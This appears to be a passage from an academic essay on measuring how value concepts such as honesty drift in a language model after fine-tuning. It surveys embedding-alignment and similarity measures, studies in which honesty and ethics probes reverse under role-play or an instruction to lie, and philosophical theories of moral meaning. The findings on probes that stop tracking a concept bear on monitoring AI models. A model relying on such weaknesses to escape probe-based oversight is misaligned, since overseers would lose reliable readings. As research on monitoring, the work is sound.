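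A critic might accept all this and still ask how similar two meanings have to be. Grindrod and colleagues offer two answers. One is that understanding comes in degrees, and people call it a failure only when they notice a difference. For example, a guest says he likes peas, the cook serves marrowfat peas, which he dislikes, and they discover at dinner that they meant slightly different things by "peas". The other answer is that how much similarity is needed is an empirical question, which we can settle by observing when people complain. Both answers are reasonable for a word like "peas", but they are less reassuring for a concept such as consent, where the first complaint may come after serious harm and the people who rely on a model may not be able to notice that anything has shifted.

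The experiments have limited bearing on fine-tuning. Grindrod and colleagues discuss only four words, which are too few to establish what proportion of words change, and none of them names a value. They also acknowledge that Word2vec involves chance, so two runs on identical text give different vectors. They report no repeat run on the Wikipedia articles alone, so it is unclear how much of the change in "atomism" came from the encyclopedia rather than from chance.

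More importantly, they built each model afresh from the old and new text together, so Stein's 1,405 uses of "know" were still in the training text and outweighed Hemingway's three. A developer who fine-tunes a model usually starts from the numbers that earlier training produced and trains only on the new material. The old uses of "honest" survive only in those numbers, which the new training can overwrite, so a word's long history might protect it much less. The experiments also differ from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers instead of new text. Grindrod and colleagues say in a footnote that chatbots with this kind of further training depart to that extent from the distributional approach their paper defends.

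## How can one tell whether a concept in a model has drifted?

To see how fine-tuning changed a model's concept of honesty, a researcher can run the same texts through the model before and after training and compare the activations. The result can depend on which measure she uses, because the common measures ignore different kinds of change. A change that sharply lowers one score may leave another unchanged.

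The obvious measure of absolute drift is the cosine between the old honesty direction and the new one. It doesn't measure changes in the direction's length or, more seriously, in its position relative to other concepts. If the cosine falls to 0.8, honesty may have moved away from candour and tact, or the whole space may have rotated, leaving the angles between the three unchanged.

### Tracing the history of "awful"

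People who study the history of words face the same ambiguity. "Awful" once meant "full of awe" and now means "terrible". *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) traced changes like this by computing separate word vectors for each decade of large historical text collections, most of them going back to about 1800. Vectors from different decades are not directly comparable, because training involves chance. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) points out that even two models trained on the same text can have the same nearest neighbours for every word while all the coordinates differ.

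Hamilton and colleagues removed the arbitrary rotation with a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Put the earlier vectors in a table X and the later ones in a table Y, with one row per word, and find the rotation Q (reflections also count) that brings X as close as possible to Y:

D(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖, where QᵀQ = I

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The best Q is UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, a standard factorisation. Rotation preserves the cosine between any two words from the same decade, so the alignment doesn't change the relations among them. The cosine between a word's aligned old vector and its new one shows how far the word has moved. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) describes this two-step procedure as the predominant approach.

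*Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala across several centuries, reports the remaining misfit D separately from the size of the rotation, ‖Q − I‖. When the two spaces come from separate training runs, the size of the rotation is arbitrary. But a fine-tuned model starts from the original model's coordinates, so fine-tuning must have caused any large rotation between them.

A word's displacement doesn't show where it moved, so Hamilton and colleagues also measured its similarity to particular words. They compiled a list of 28 known shifts from dictionaries and earlier research. "Awful", for example, should have moved towards "disgusting" and "mess" and away from "impressive" and "majestic". They computed the cosine similarity of each pair of words in each decade and tested whether it rose or fell as expected. With Word2vec vectors from the largest English collection, every pair's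 similarity changed in the expected direction, and 89 per cent of the trends were statistically significant.

The neighbour check matters most when nobody knows in advance which words have changed. Hamilton and colleagues used three methods of building word vectors, and for each method they listed the ten words in English fiction that moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged each word by its neighbours and the historical literature. "Wanting" had really changed, as its neighbours went from "lacking" and "deficient" to "wishing" and "something". Seven of the ten changes were real with Word2vec, but only four and one were real with the other two methods. Among the false alarms, "romance" had moved because scanned novels sometimes included advertisements, and "male" had kept its meaning but now turned up in discussions of gender equality. Fine-tuning could produce similar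 false alarms. A model trained on customer-service transcripts might place "honest" nearer to "refund" without any change in what it treats as honest.

The same researchers then turned the neighbour check into a measure of its own. In a companion paper, *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016), they took a word's 25 nearest neighbours in each of two decades, pooled them, and listed the word's cosines with all of them in each decade. The local change is one minus the cosine between the two lists:

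local change = 1 − cos(s_old, s_new)

The local measure needs no alignment, because it uses only cosines within a decade. It also picks out different words than displacement after alignment does. "Cell", which went from prisons to phones, changed more by the local measure, as did "virus" and "gay", while "actually", "promise" and "must" changed more by displacement. "Must" matters for anyone studying values, because it moved from obligation ("we must have faith") towards inference ("you must have heard"), and a researcher who checked only the local measure could underrate that change.

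### Comparing relations directly

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does for a whole set of concepts roughly what Laakso and Cottrell did for colour samples. For each model, list the dissimilarity of every pair of concepts, for instance one minus their cosine, and correlate the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = ρ( v(X), v(Y) )

With n concepts, each list v has n(n − 1)/2 entries. The correlation ρ usually compares ranks, so RSA does not detect any change that keeps the pairs in the same order from most to least similar.

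Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts the average row from each table, giving X_c and Y_c, and then computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖X_cᵀY_c‖² / ( ‖X_cᵀX_c‖ · ‖Y_cᵀY_c‖ )

The score is 1 when the two arrangements differ only in rotation and overall size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) explains it as a test of whether pairs with a high inner product in one space also have a high inner product in the other. Inner products grow with vector length, so a few very long vectors can dominate the score.

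The overlap of nearest neighbours is the coarsest of these measures. If N_k(i; X) is the set of the k concepts closest to concept i in the old model, then

overlap = (1/n) Σ_i |N_k(i; X) ∩ N_k(i; Y)| / k

It ignores exact distances, the order of the neighbours within the set, and everything that happens outside it.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that a similarity measure should ignore exactly the changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. One such change is adding the same vector to every activation. This changes the cosines between raw activations, and it changes Procrustes distance unless the researcher centres the activations first. It doesn't change concept directions computed by subtraction. For example, if the activations for every honest and every deceptive text shift by (5, 5), the difference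 between the two averages stays the same. So for the same pair of models, a study that compares concept directions can reach a different conclusion from one that compares the activations of the word "honesty".

### Four concepts in a plane

Suppose a model has only two dimensions, with the directions for honesty at 0°, candour at 30°, tact at 80° and cruelty at 180°. Fine-tuning might rotate all four by 40°. The cosine between honesty's new and original directions would then be 0.77, but honesty would still be 30° from candour and directly opposite cruelty. Alternatively, fine-tuning might move only candour, to 60°. Honesty's direction would not change, but its cosine with candour would drop from 0.87 to 0.50.

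| Measure | Everything rotates by 40° | Only candour moves, to 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty's cosine with its old self | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Honesty's cosine with candour (0.87 before) | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0.45 |
| RSA, by ranks | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Concepts that keep their nearest neighbour | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

RSA and CKA scores barely change when candour moves, although the move doubles the angle between candour and honesty. Only two of the six pairs change rank. Candour and tact become the closest pair, and honesty and candour become the second closest. Candour is still honesty's nearest neighbour, so a neighbour check on honesty alone would miss the move.

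Procrustes alignment has a different weakness here. It uses the rotation that best fits all four concepts, which is about 7°. After alignment, honesty appears to have moved by 7° although it stayed still, and candour appears to have moved by 23° instead of 30°. With a thousand stationary concepts in the plane, the error would be a few hundredths of a degree, so a researcher should fit the alignment on many concepts, not just the few she is studying.

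If relations make a concept what it is, the rotation did not change the concept of honesty. A developer would need to replace a probe she fitted before training, because it would now point 40° away from honesty, but the probe is not part of the model's concept. The model's later layers may have turned along with the concepts. Klabunde and colleagues report an argument that a following layer could reverse such a transformation and leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

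However, "everything" has to include more than these four concepts. If the four turned together while law, money and friendship stayed in place, every relational score in the table would still be perfect, because the table covers only relations among the four. The researcher would miss that honesty had moved relative to law.

Candour's move is harder to judge. An atomist can say that candour changed and honesty didn't, just as a man can become an uncle when his sister has a baby without changing himself. A holist would say that honesty changed too, because one of its three relations is now different. A molecularist would ask whether the meaning of honesty depends on candour.

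The pattern of changes helps to locate the cause. All three of candour's relations changed, while honesty, tact and cruelty each changed only in relation to candour. The most natural description is that candour changed a great deal and honesty changed in one respect. We can't tell from the angles whether that change in honesty matters, because that depends on which inferences the model draws. Before training, the model might have inferred from "Anna was not candid about the brakes" that Anna was less than honest. If it no longer does, its concept of honesty has changed in a way that matters. If it still does, the lower cosine between candour and honesty may reflect some other difference in how the two words occur.

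None of these scores measures whether the model still acts honestly. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models can have representations that look similar but produce different outputs, or the reverse.

### Readings that change without training

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reading can reverse while the model's weights stay the same. The examples so far have assumed that a difference between two readings comes from training.

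The researchers, at Google DeepMind, worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions and presented each one to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", recording the activation at the answer. They then trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using questions with nothing before them in the conversation. To summarise how well the probe separates the answers to a set of questions, they used a margin:

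margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, and a⁻ is the incorrect one. The margin is positive when correct answers score higher overall and negative when incorrect answers do.

In the simplest experiment, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. Two examples follow, including one in which the model answers that the Earth is larger than the sun. This prompt turned the margin for factual questions negative. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second probe on ethics questions, and its margin turned negative too. Someone who saw the ethics readings from before and after the prompt, but not the prompt itself, might conclude that the model had swapped right and wrong.

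The probe may instead have learned to detect the answer the model is expected to give, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. With no earlier conversation, this is also the factually or ethically correct answer, but opposite day reverses which answer is expected. To rule out this explanation, they trained a new factuality probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so it had to find a signal that stayed the same whether or not the model was supposed to answer backwards. They didn't do the same for ethics, so the ethics result shows that a direction that tracks ethics in one context can fail in another, but not that the model's concept of ethics reversed.

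The improved factuality probe still reversed in other conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness; in another, it makes increasingly grand claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The researchers inserted these scripts as though Gemma had written them, then asked questions. The probe kept roughly its original margins on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation.

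The model's answers followed a similar pattern. It answered 99 per cent of the general factual questions correctly with no earlier conversation and 95 per cent after either script, while its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero. On opposite day, accuracy on the general questions also fell, to 12 per cent. General questions are therefore useful for comparison but unreliable for detecting drift, because a model can still answer them correctly when its answers about whatever the user has been discussing have reversed.

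Lampinen and colleagues think the model represents statements according to the role it is playing. Several further results support them:

- When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker.
- A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect than a conversation in which the model itself seemed to claim consciousness.
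- After the chakra conversation, one extra exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the readings part of the way back.

Settled beliefs would be unlikely to switch back and forth with each speaker, so role-playing seems the better explanation. But the researchers have not found the mechanism, and they tested only a small set of conversations. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. The opposite-day reversals also occurred in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

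Fine-tuning could also make a model adopt some role by default, and an old probe might then give reversed readings even though the model can still draw the original distinction. One way to check is to estimate the direction again in the new condition. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representations in Motion* for instructions to be honest and instructions to lie, mainly in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each condition, they used subtraction to find the direction from false to true statements at each layer. The two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers where true and false statements first separated, perpendicular in the middle layers, and almost opposite in the later ones.

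In the early and middle layers, probes could separate true statements from false ones with high accuracy under either instruction. The researchers think the model first retrieves the fact, then changes its representation to follow the instruction to lie. Similar reversals occurred when Yang and colleagues told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when a spatial puzzle required it to swap left and right to answer from another person's viewpoint, so the reversal isn't specific to truth or deception. When the model didn't know the answers, true and false statements were less separable, and there was no well-defined direction to compare.

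### How context moves concepts

If context moved concepts at random, it would be hard to measure drift at all. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, find more order than that. They studied 23 models from six families, with between 0.4 and 32 billion parameters, before any instruction tuning. Their neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by a word. Five other prompts directed attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge. A word's displacement is the difference between its activations in two prompts:

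φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

Here r is the activation of word w, τ is one of the five prompts and τ₀ is the neutral one.

In a vocabulary of about a thousand words, no single direction accounted for more than about 15 per cent of the variation in how words moved when the prompt changed. Changing the prompt therefore doesn't simply rotate the whole space or add one vector to every word. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, with correlations between concreteness and directional spread of −0.21 to −0.41. Value words are mostly abstract. "Goodness", for example, scores 1.38 in the concreteness ratings the researchers used, compared with 4.96 for "carpet". Changing the prompt might therefore scatter value concepts more than most others, which would make it easier to mistake an effect of the prompt for one of training.

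The pattern of displacements was nevertheless similar from model to model. Hu and colleagues held back one word and measured how similar its displacement was to those of other words in Qwen2.5-7B. They then predicted how the held-back word would move in a different model by averaging the other words' displacements there, weighted by these similarities. For models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, the predictions were more accurate than those made with the similarities shuffled, in both the size and the direction of the movement. The arrangement of concepts relative to one another was also similar across models, with CKA above 0.7 at matching depths for most pairs. This similarity was much lower when the researchers scrambled which words went with which prompts.

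Hu and colleagues conclude that the relations between concepts stay stable even as context moves the concepts themselves. Their evidence mainly supports the claim that different models relate concepts similarly in the same context. It doesn't establish that a single model keeps those relations from one context to the next. The prompts were also single sentences, and none gave the model a role to play, so the regularities may not hold in long conversations like those Lampinen and colleagues studied. The regularities do suggest that researchers can estimate the effect of ordinary context and separate it from the effect of training.

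### Controls for a drift study

The simplest precaution is to give both versions of the model identical prompts, with the concept in the same position and the same conversation before it. One prompt is not enough, because a reading that is stable in a neutral sentence may reverse in a role-play. It is better to choose a set of contexts in advance, including some role-plays, and compare the two versions within each context. Averaging over contexts first could hide a reversal in one of them.

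Researchers need to estimate each concept's direction again after training and keep the old estimate. Testing the old direction shows whether an existing monitor still works, and testing the new one shows whether the model still separates honest texts from deceptive ones. Researchers should measure relations between concepts using only the new directions, because comparing the old honesty direction with a new candour direction mixes absolute drift with relational drift. The new estimates require plenty of text, since the directions that Scherbakov and colleagues extracted from only a few stories differed even without any training in between.

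Some of the comparison concepts should have nothing to do with values. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues show why in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which re-examines an influential finding that related concepts form regular shapes and stand at right angles in certain ways. Random concepts produced the same geometry, and even opposites showed the same right angles, because the original method had transformed a high-dimensional space so that almost everything was nearly perpendicular to almost everything else. Likewise, finding that honesty stayed perpendicular to another concept would be uninformative if random concepts did too.

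The controls should also resemble the value words in frequency and abstractness. Hamilton and colleagues warn that one of their methods makes common words look more stable than rare ones simply because there is more text to estimate them from. "Proposal" is a better comparison for "honesty" than "carpet" is, given what Hu and colleagues found about abstract words.

A score should also be compared with its noise baseline, the score that unrelated representations would get. For CKA, this baseline can be high. Gröger and colleagues show that it rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples. For n examples of pure noise spread evenly over d dimensions, it is roughly d/(n + d), so two unrelated representations of a hundred concepts in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.98. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the inflation is usually smaller. The baseline for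 neighbour overlap is only k/(n − 1), or about 1 per cent for ten neighbours among a thousand examples.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which example in one model goes with which in the other, recompute the score many times, and take a high threshold t from the results, such as the 95th percentile. The corrected score is

s_corrected = max( (s − t) / (1 − t), 0 )

for a measure with a maximum of 1. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models, in which earlier work had reported that more capable language models agree more closely with vision models. Before correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability. After correction this fell to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They also show that picking the best-matching pair of layers inflates agreement, because a search over many pairs will turn up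 some high scores by luck. For the same reason, a researcher who reports only the layer with the most drift will exaggerate the drift.

Shuffling tests whether two representations have anything in common, which is seldom in doubt for a model and its fine-tuned copy. A drift study also needs an estimate of how much the measurements would differ if nothing relevant had changed. Estimating each direction once from each half of the texts, in the same model, gives the measurement error. Fine-tuning another copy on neutral material for the same number of steps shows how far the directions would move under any training. Suppose honesty's cosine with candour falls from 0.87 to 0.80 after fine-tuning. If the estimates from the two halves differ by 0.02 and the cosine falls by 0.06 in the neutral copy, little of the drop can be attributed to what the model learned about honesty from the training data.

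## Can relations alone fix what a value word picks out?

A drift study might find that every angle between honesty and its neighbours is the same after fine-tuning as before, in every context the researcher tried. This would be very reassuring if relations make a concept what it is, but a pattern of relations might fit more than one set of things, much as a street plan without names might fit two towns. Philosophers of ethics have argued about this for decades, because some of them define moral words by their places in a network.

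### Moral functionalism

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended the best-known theory of this kind, moral functionalism, in 1995, and Jackson developed it in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). It starts from folk morality, the moral opinions and habits of reasoning that ordinary people share. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, divide folk morality into three kinds of clause:

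- Input clauses go from nonmoral descriptions to moral ones. Killing, for example, is typically wrong.
- Internal role clauses connect moral terms with each other. Many people accept that the best available act is always permissible.
- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with conduct. People who come to believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

These roughly match the moves into, within and out of language that Sellars described. "Right" picks out whatever property fills the rightness place in the whole network.

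A technique from Frank Ramsey and David Lewis keeps this definition from being circular. Write folk morality as one long sentence T(M₁, …, Mₙ), where the Ms are all the moral terms, and replace each moral term with a variable. Then

y is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [ y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ) ]

where xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right". No moral word remains after "if and only if".

A simple folk morality might have two moral terms, "wrong" and "permissible", and three clauses: killing is typically wrong, nothing is both wrong and permissible, and people who believe an act is wrong tend to avoid it. Replacing the moral terms with variables gives the claim that there are two properties, x₁ and x₂, such that killing typically has x₁, nothing has both, and people who believe an act has x₁ tend to avoid it. To be wrong is to have x₁, and to be permissible is to have x₂.

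Some of the clauses may turn out to be false. Elliott and Isserow explain in *Moral Kombat* that a term picks out whatever comes closest to playing its role, as long as it comes close enough. Jackson and Pettit compare this with "atom", a word physicists kept when they learned that atoms can be split. The theory can therefore tolerate some drift, since the same property may still best fit a slightly altered network. Jackson also ties meaning to mature folk morality, the theory people would converge on after removing the inconsistencies in their present views. That stops the meaning of "right" from changing whenever opinions do, but nobody has written the mature theory down, so a researcher can't test a model against it.

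### The permutation problem

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith objected that a definition of this kind may lose too much when it removes the moral words. In his example, most commonplaces about red relate it to other colours or to the way red things look. If we replace every colour word with a variable, including the one in "looks red", what remains may be just as true of yellow. Smith worried that the same could happen with moral words, which people explain largely in terms of one another.

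If we remove the first and third clauses of the tiny folk morality, for example, the only claim that remains is that there are two properties that nothing has together. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves that claim unchanged, so "wrong" and "permissible" now have the same definition.

Jackson and Pettit can reply that nobody should delete those clauses. "Killing" and "avoid" are not moral words, so they keep their ordinary meanings in the definition and show which variable stands for wrongness. This seems to me the right reply for "wrong", which has many connections to non-moral words, but it works only because the definition includes some of those connections. A researcher who measures angles among value directions has only the clauses that relate moral words to each other.

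### Twenty values on a circle

The Schwartz circle, a psychological model that places compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, makes the problem exact. Suppose a circle has 20 equally spaced values, numbered 0 to 19, with care for others at 0 and power over others at 10. Suppose also that the similarity of two values depends only on how far apart they are:

similarity(i, j) = cos( 18° × (i − j) )

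Neighbouring values have a similarity of 0.95, values five places apart have a similarity of 0, and opposite values have a similarity of −1.

There are 20! (about 2.4 quintillion) ways to assign 20 names to the 20 places, but only 40 preserve every pairwise similarity. Twenty are rotations, which move each name the same number of places round the circle (i → i + r), including the rotation by zero places, which changes nothing. The other 20 are reflections, which also reverse the order (i → r − i). In both cases r runs from 0 to 19.

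Relations therefore rule out nearly every wrong assignment, but not the most worrying one, in which rotating the names by ten places swaps every value with its opposite. Care moves to where power was, and each value still has its old neighbours. Procrustes distance would be zero, and RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap scores would all be perfect.

Absolute drift would be large, with a cosine of −1 between care's old and new directions, but a harmless half-turn of the whole space would produce the same cosine. The exchange of care and domination matters only if the model's later layers stayed the same, because they would then process a story about care as they used to process one about domination.

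An anchor is any fact from outside the circle that ties a value to its place. Knowing where care belongs rules out 38 of the 40 assignments, leaving the correct one and its mirror image. Also knowing the place of power, which is opposite care, doesn't help, because the mirror image keeps both values in place. Knowing the place of any other value would rule out the mirror image. In practice, researchers get their anchors from the labelled texts they use to find a concept direction, so they don't rely on the geometry alone to identify which direction is care.

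### Irregular networks

Values spaced evenly around a circle are an unusually hard case. If one value moves by 3°, only the original labelling preserves all the distances. Real concepts are much less evenly arranged, and there are many more than 20, so their relations may determine a unique match.

Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky tested this idea in simulations in 2002. Their algorithm received the similarities between concepts within each of two systems, but not which concepts matched across the two. It often found the right matches from those similarities alone. It did much better when they added a little outside information about some of the concepts, because each correct match helped to settle others, as an anchor does on the circle.

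Work on language models also supports this reply. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, cites the same kind of dictionary-free translation as Piantadosi and Hill. Such translation would be impossible if the two sets of word vectors had many symmetries, so permutation is probably not a serious obstacle to matching the concepts of a whole language.

It may be more serious for a small set of values. In the circle with one displaced value, swapping every value with its opposite would change each cosine by at most about 0.05. Directions estimated from a handful of stories vary by far more than that, so a researcher could mistake the swapped arrangement for the original.

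Even a unique match shows only which of one speaker's concepts corresponds to which of another's, not what those concepts refer to.

### Newman's objection

Jackson and Pettit anchored "wrong" with words such as "killing", whose meaning they took for granted. In a model trained only on text, "killing" is just another vector. If we replace the nonmoral words with variables too, the definition requires only that the world contain some things and properties arranged in a certain pattern.

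Bertrand Russell argued that we know the physical world only through its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this claim amounts to very little, because any collection of enough objects has any structure you like. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs, and we can choose the pairs freely. Suppose a model represents honesty as close to candour and far from cruelty. If we stipulate that a teapot is "close" to a spoon and "far" from a boot, these objects have the same structure as the model's three concepts.

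The usual reply is that only some relations count. Nobody would accept "close" in the kitchen example as a real relation, but causing harm and intending to deceive are relations that matter apart from anyone's wish to find a match. Søgaard offers a version of this reply for language models in a footnote, where he argues that a match between their representations and the world is not trivial because the metric, cosine distance, is fixed in advance.

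Cosine fixes the relation inside the model, but Newman's trick works by choosing the relation in the world. A researcher has to fix that relation in advance too, for example by comparing a model's value words with people's answers to a questionnaire. A good match would then be a discovery, though only about how closely the model resembles those answers.

Søgaard also draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who requires that a system use the match. The system must be sensitive to relations among its representations, those relations must correspond to relations in the world that matter to it, and the correspondence must help explain the system's success directly. Søgaard thinks language models meet these conditions, since they perform better when their geometry resembles that of other languages or of databases of facts. The case is less clear for moral words. A model predicts human writing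 better if it can tell what people find cruel, but that ability may not help a model being trained to pass programming tests.

Inferential role theorists have another way to limit what a word can pick out. Gilbert Harman extends a concept's role beyond the head, to the things people perceive and act on. Block's roles include perceptual input and behaviour but stop at the edge of the body, so he leaves reference to wide meaning. On either view a teapot could not be honesty, because nobody calls a teapot honest on seeing it or trusts it with money as a result. Both views rely on relations that reach outside the network of words, so they answer Newman only for those who have already given up the claim that relations among concepts are enough.

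### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that even a fully anchored network fixes too much, because any two communities with different moral theories will be talking about different things. This is the opposite of the permutation problem, which is that a network may fix too little.

They introduced a planet called Moral Twin Earth in the early 1990s to make the point. In Elliott and Isserow's retelling, Sonya comes from Earth and Kano from another world, Outworld. Earth's folk morality is broadly consequentialist, meaning it judges acts by their results. Outworld's is more deontological, with duties that hold whatever the results. People on both worlds use "right" and "obligatory" to think about well-being, treat these judgments as very important and usually act on them. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says it is not. Each claim is true according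 to the speaker's own folk morality.

They seem to disagree. But if moral functionalism is correct, Sonya's word picks out one property and Kano's picks out another, so both can be right. It would be as if one had called the president a crook and the other had denied it, but they meant the presidents of different countries. Horgan and Timmons use this example in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996). They call a theory chauvinistic if it turns real disagreements into misunderstandings by tying meaning too closely to one group's use of a word.

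Jackson and Pettit's optimistic answer is that people will agree on the important clauses once they have thought everything through. Their pessimistic answer is that people may not agree, in which case some moral disputes will turn out to be verbal. They add that no theory can guarantee a shared meaning. A linguist, whatever her view of ethics, has to find out whether "morally good" means the same as the Croatian "moralno dobro".

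I think Elliott and Isserow have a better reply. On their view, disagreement depends on the attitudes behind the words, so people can disagree without meaning the same thing. They also explain why the case is so convincing. We take Kano to be talking about morality because his word plays nearly the same part in his life as Sonya's does in hers. If the Outworlders called an act "right" only when it involved vigorous exercise, we would conclude that they were talking about fitness.

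The versions of a model before and after fine-tuning can be in the same position as Sonya and Kano. For example, the earlier version might call giving to charity obligatory and the later one might deny that it is. A strict functionalist might say that the model's concept of obligation has changed, while most people would say that the model has changed its verdict. The developer can object to the new answers without settling this. A changed verdict is weak evidence that the concept didn't survive, particularly when the model still uses "obligatory" to weigh people's interests and give advice.

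### A role in deciding what to do

Sonya might learn which acts are obligatory in each sense and still wonder whether to give to charity. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues more generally that factual knowledge of what we ought to do "does not settle what to do". This suggests that a word is moral because of its connection with decisions.

Ralph Wedgwood built a theory on that connection in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001). He proposed that a moral term's meaning is its role in practical reasoning, the kind of reasoning that ends in a choice. Roughly, if Anna accepts that telling the buyer about the brakes is a better thing for her to do than keeping quiet, she is committed to preferring to tell him. "Better" stands for whatever relation makes it correct to reason this way. Wedgwood holds that this role is enough to distinguish the term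 from every other and to determine what it stands for.

This would handle the Moral Twin Earth case. Sonya and Kano both use "obligatory" to settle what to do, so they can mean the same thing by it and still disagree about charity. It would also prevent "better" and "worse" from being swapped, since people choose what they think is better.

Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". They argue that, on one reading of what he requires of a competent speaker, his account gives no reason to think that the word stands for a normative property at all. A related drawback, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), is that defining moral vocabulary by how it regulates action concedes a good deal to expressivists, who think that the meaning of moral words consists entirely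 in expressing action-guiding states.

Wedgwood's theory is also of limited help with the value circle. Care and power are opposites on the circle, but people pursue both, so knowing that a value guides somebody's choices doesn't show which of the two it is. We need input clauses to tell them apart, such as "nursing a sick friend is an instance of care". The theory suits general words like "better" and "ought", but more specific ones like "honest" need additional anchors.

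If the meaning of "cruel" included its role in a model's own decisions, the model that picks the most hurtful reply would also lack the concept. The output clauses in moral functionalism needn't have this consequence, because they describe what people generally do. A model can represent that people tend to avoid acts they think are cruel, and use this to predict what they will do, without avoiding cruelty in its own decisions. Its value concept would be anchored in human decisions even though the model had no value commitment.

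### Do language models refer to anything?

All these anchors come from people who can see, act and suffer. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can have any, and Søgaard sorts their views into five camps. He distinguishes inferential meaning, which consists of relations among pieces of text, from reference, which connects words with the world. The camp names in the table are informal.

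| Position | Inferential meaning? | Reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Matching structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's geometry resembles the structure of what its words are about |
| Shared language | Yes | Yes, because the model learned its words from people who refer |
| Human feedback | Yes | Only in chatbots, through training on people's judgements |
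| Søgaard's own view | Yes | Yes, through both structure and outside sources |

Søgaard places Piantadosi and Hill in the inference-only camp, and suspects that most people who say "syntax only" would accept inferential meaning if pressed. He suggests that colour words get their reference mainly from structure and proper names mainly from their history, which seems sensible. He doesn't say which applies to moral words. They have rich relations to other words, but the things they describe have no shared appearance to match.

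Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both inferential meaning and reference. They argue that what a word means in each use depends on the speaker's intentions, and that language models have no intentions of the right kind. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, for example, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They also argue that a model gives "bat" the same vector whichever bat the text is about. This part of their case is weak, because that is true only of the vector the model first looks up.

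Their argument about inferential role is stronger. The word "and" has about the simplest role there is: "A and B" is true when A and B are both true, and false otherwise. An electrical component called an AND gate follows the same pattern, with high voltage in place of truth. As in Newman's difficulty, the pattern fits both, so it can't make something a thought about truth unless A and B already have meanings.

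They also imagine a language called English*, which has the grammar of English but completely different meanings. If its speakers produced exactly the text that English speakers produce, a model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same weights. Nothing inside the model could then determine which language it was using.

One can accept this and still think that the model's words refer. On the shared-language position, two models with identical weights could refer to different things because they learned from different communities. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this position among the sources here. Grindrod thinks philosophers have been asking whether models meet the conditions for having meaningful thoughts, when they should ask what it takes to use an existing language.

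Grindrod borrows a distinction from Gareth Evans between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal with the thing itself and can add to what the community knows about it. Consumers only pick up information that others pass on, but they refer to the thing just as fully. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod drops this requirement. He suggests that later conversation, rather than the speaker's intention, might settle what an ambiguous word referred to.

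He reaches a similar result from Ruth Millikan's theory, on which people keep reproducing a word because it is useful to both speakers and hearers. The history of those uses gives the word its function, and a particular use can have that function without fulfilling it. If this extends to moral words, "honest" could still mean honest when a fine-tuned model applied it to the wrong people, and those applications would be mistaken.

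On this view, reference can survive a lot of relational drift, but perhaps not an unlimited amount. Evans's best-known example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Travellers misunderstood the name, and although they meant to use it as others did, enough mistaken use made it refer to the island. A widely used model that misapplied "consent" might eventually change what its users mean by the word in the same way. Grindrod allows that consumers with enough influence can change a practice.

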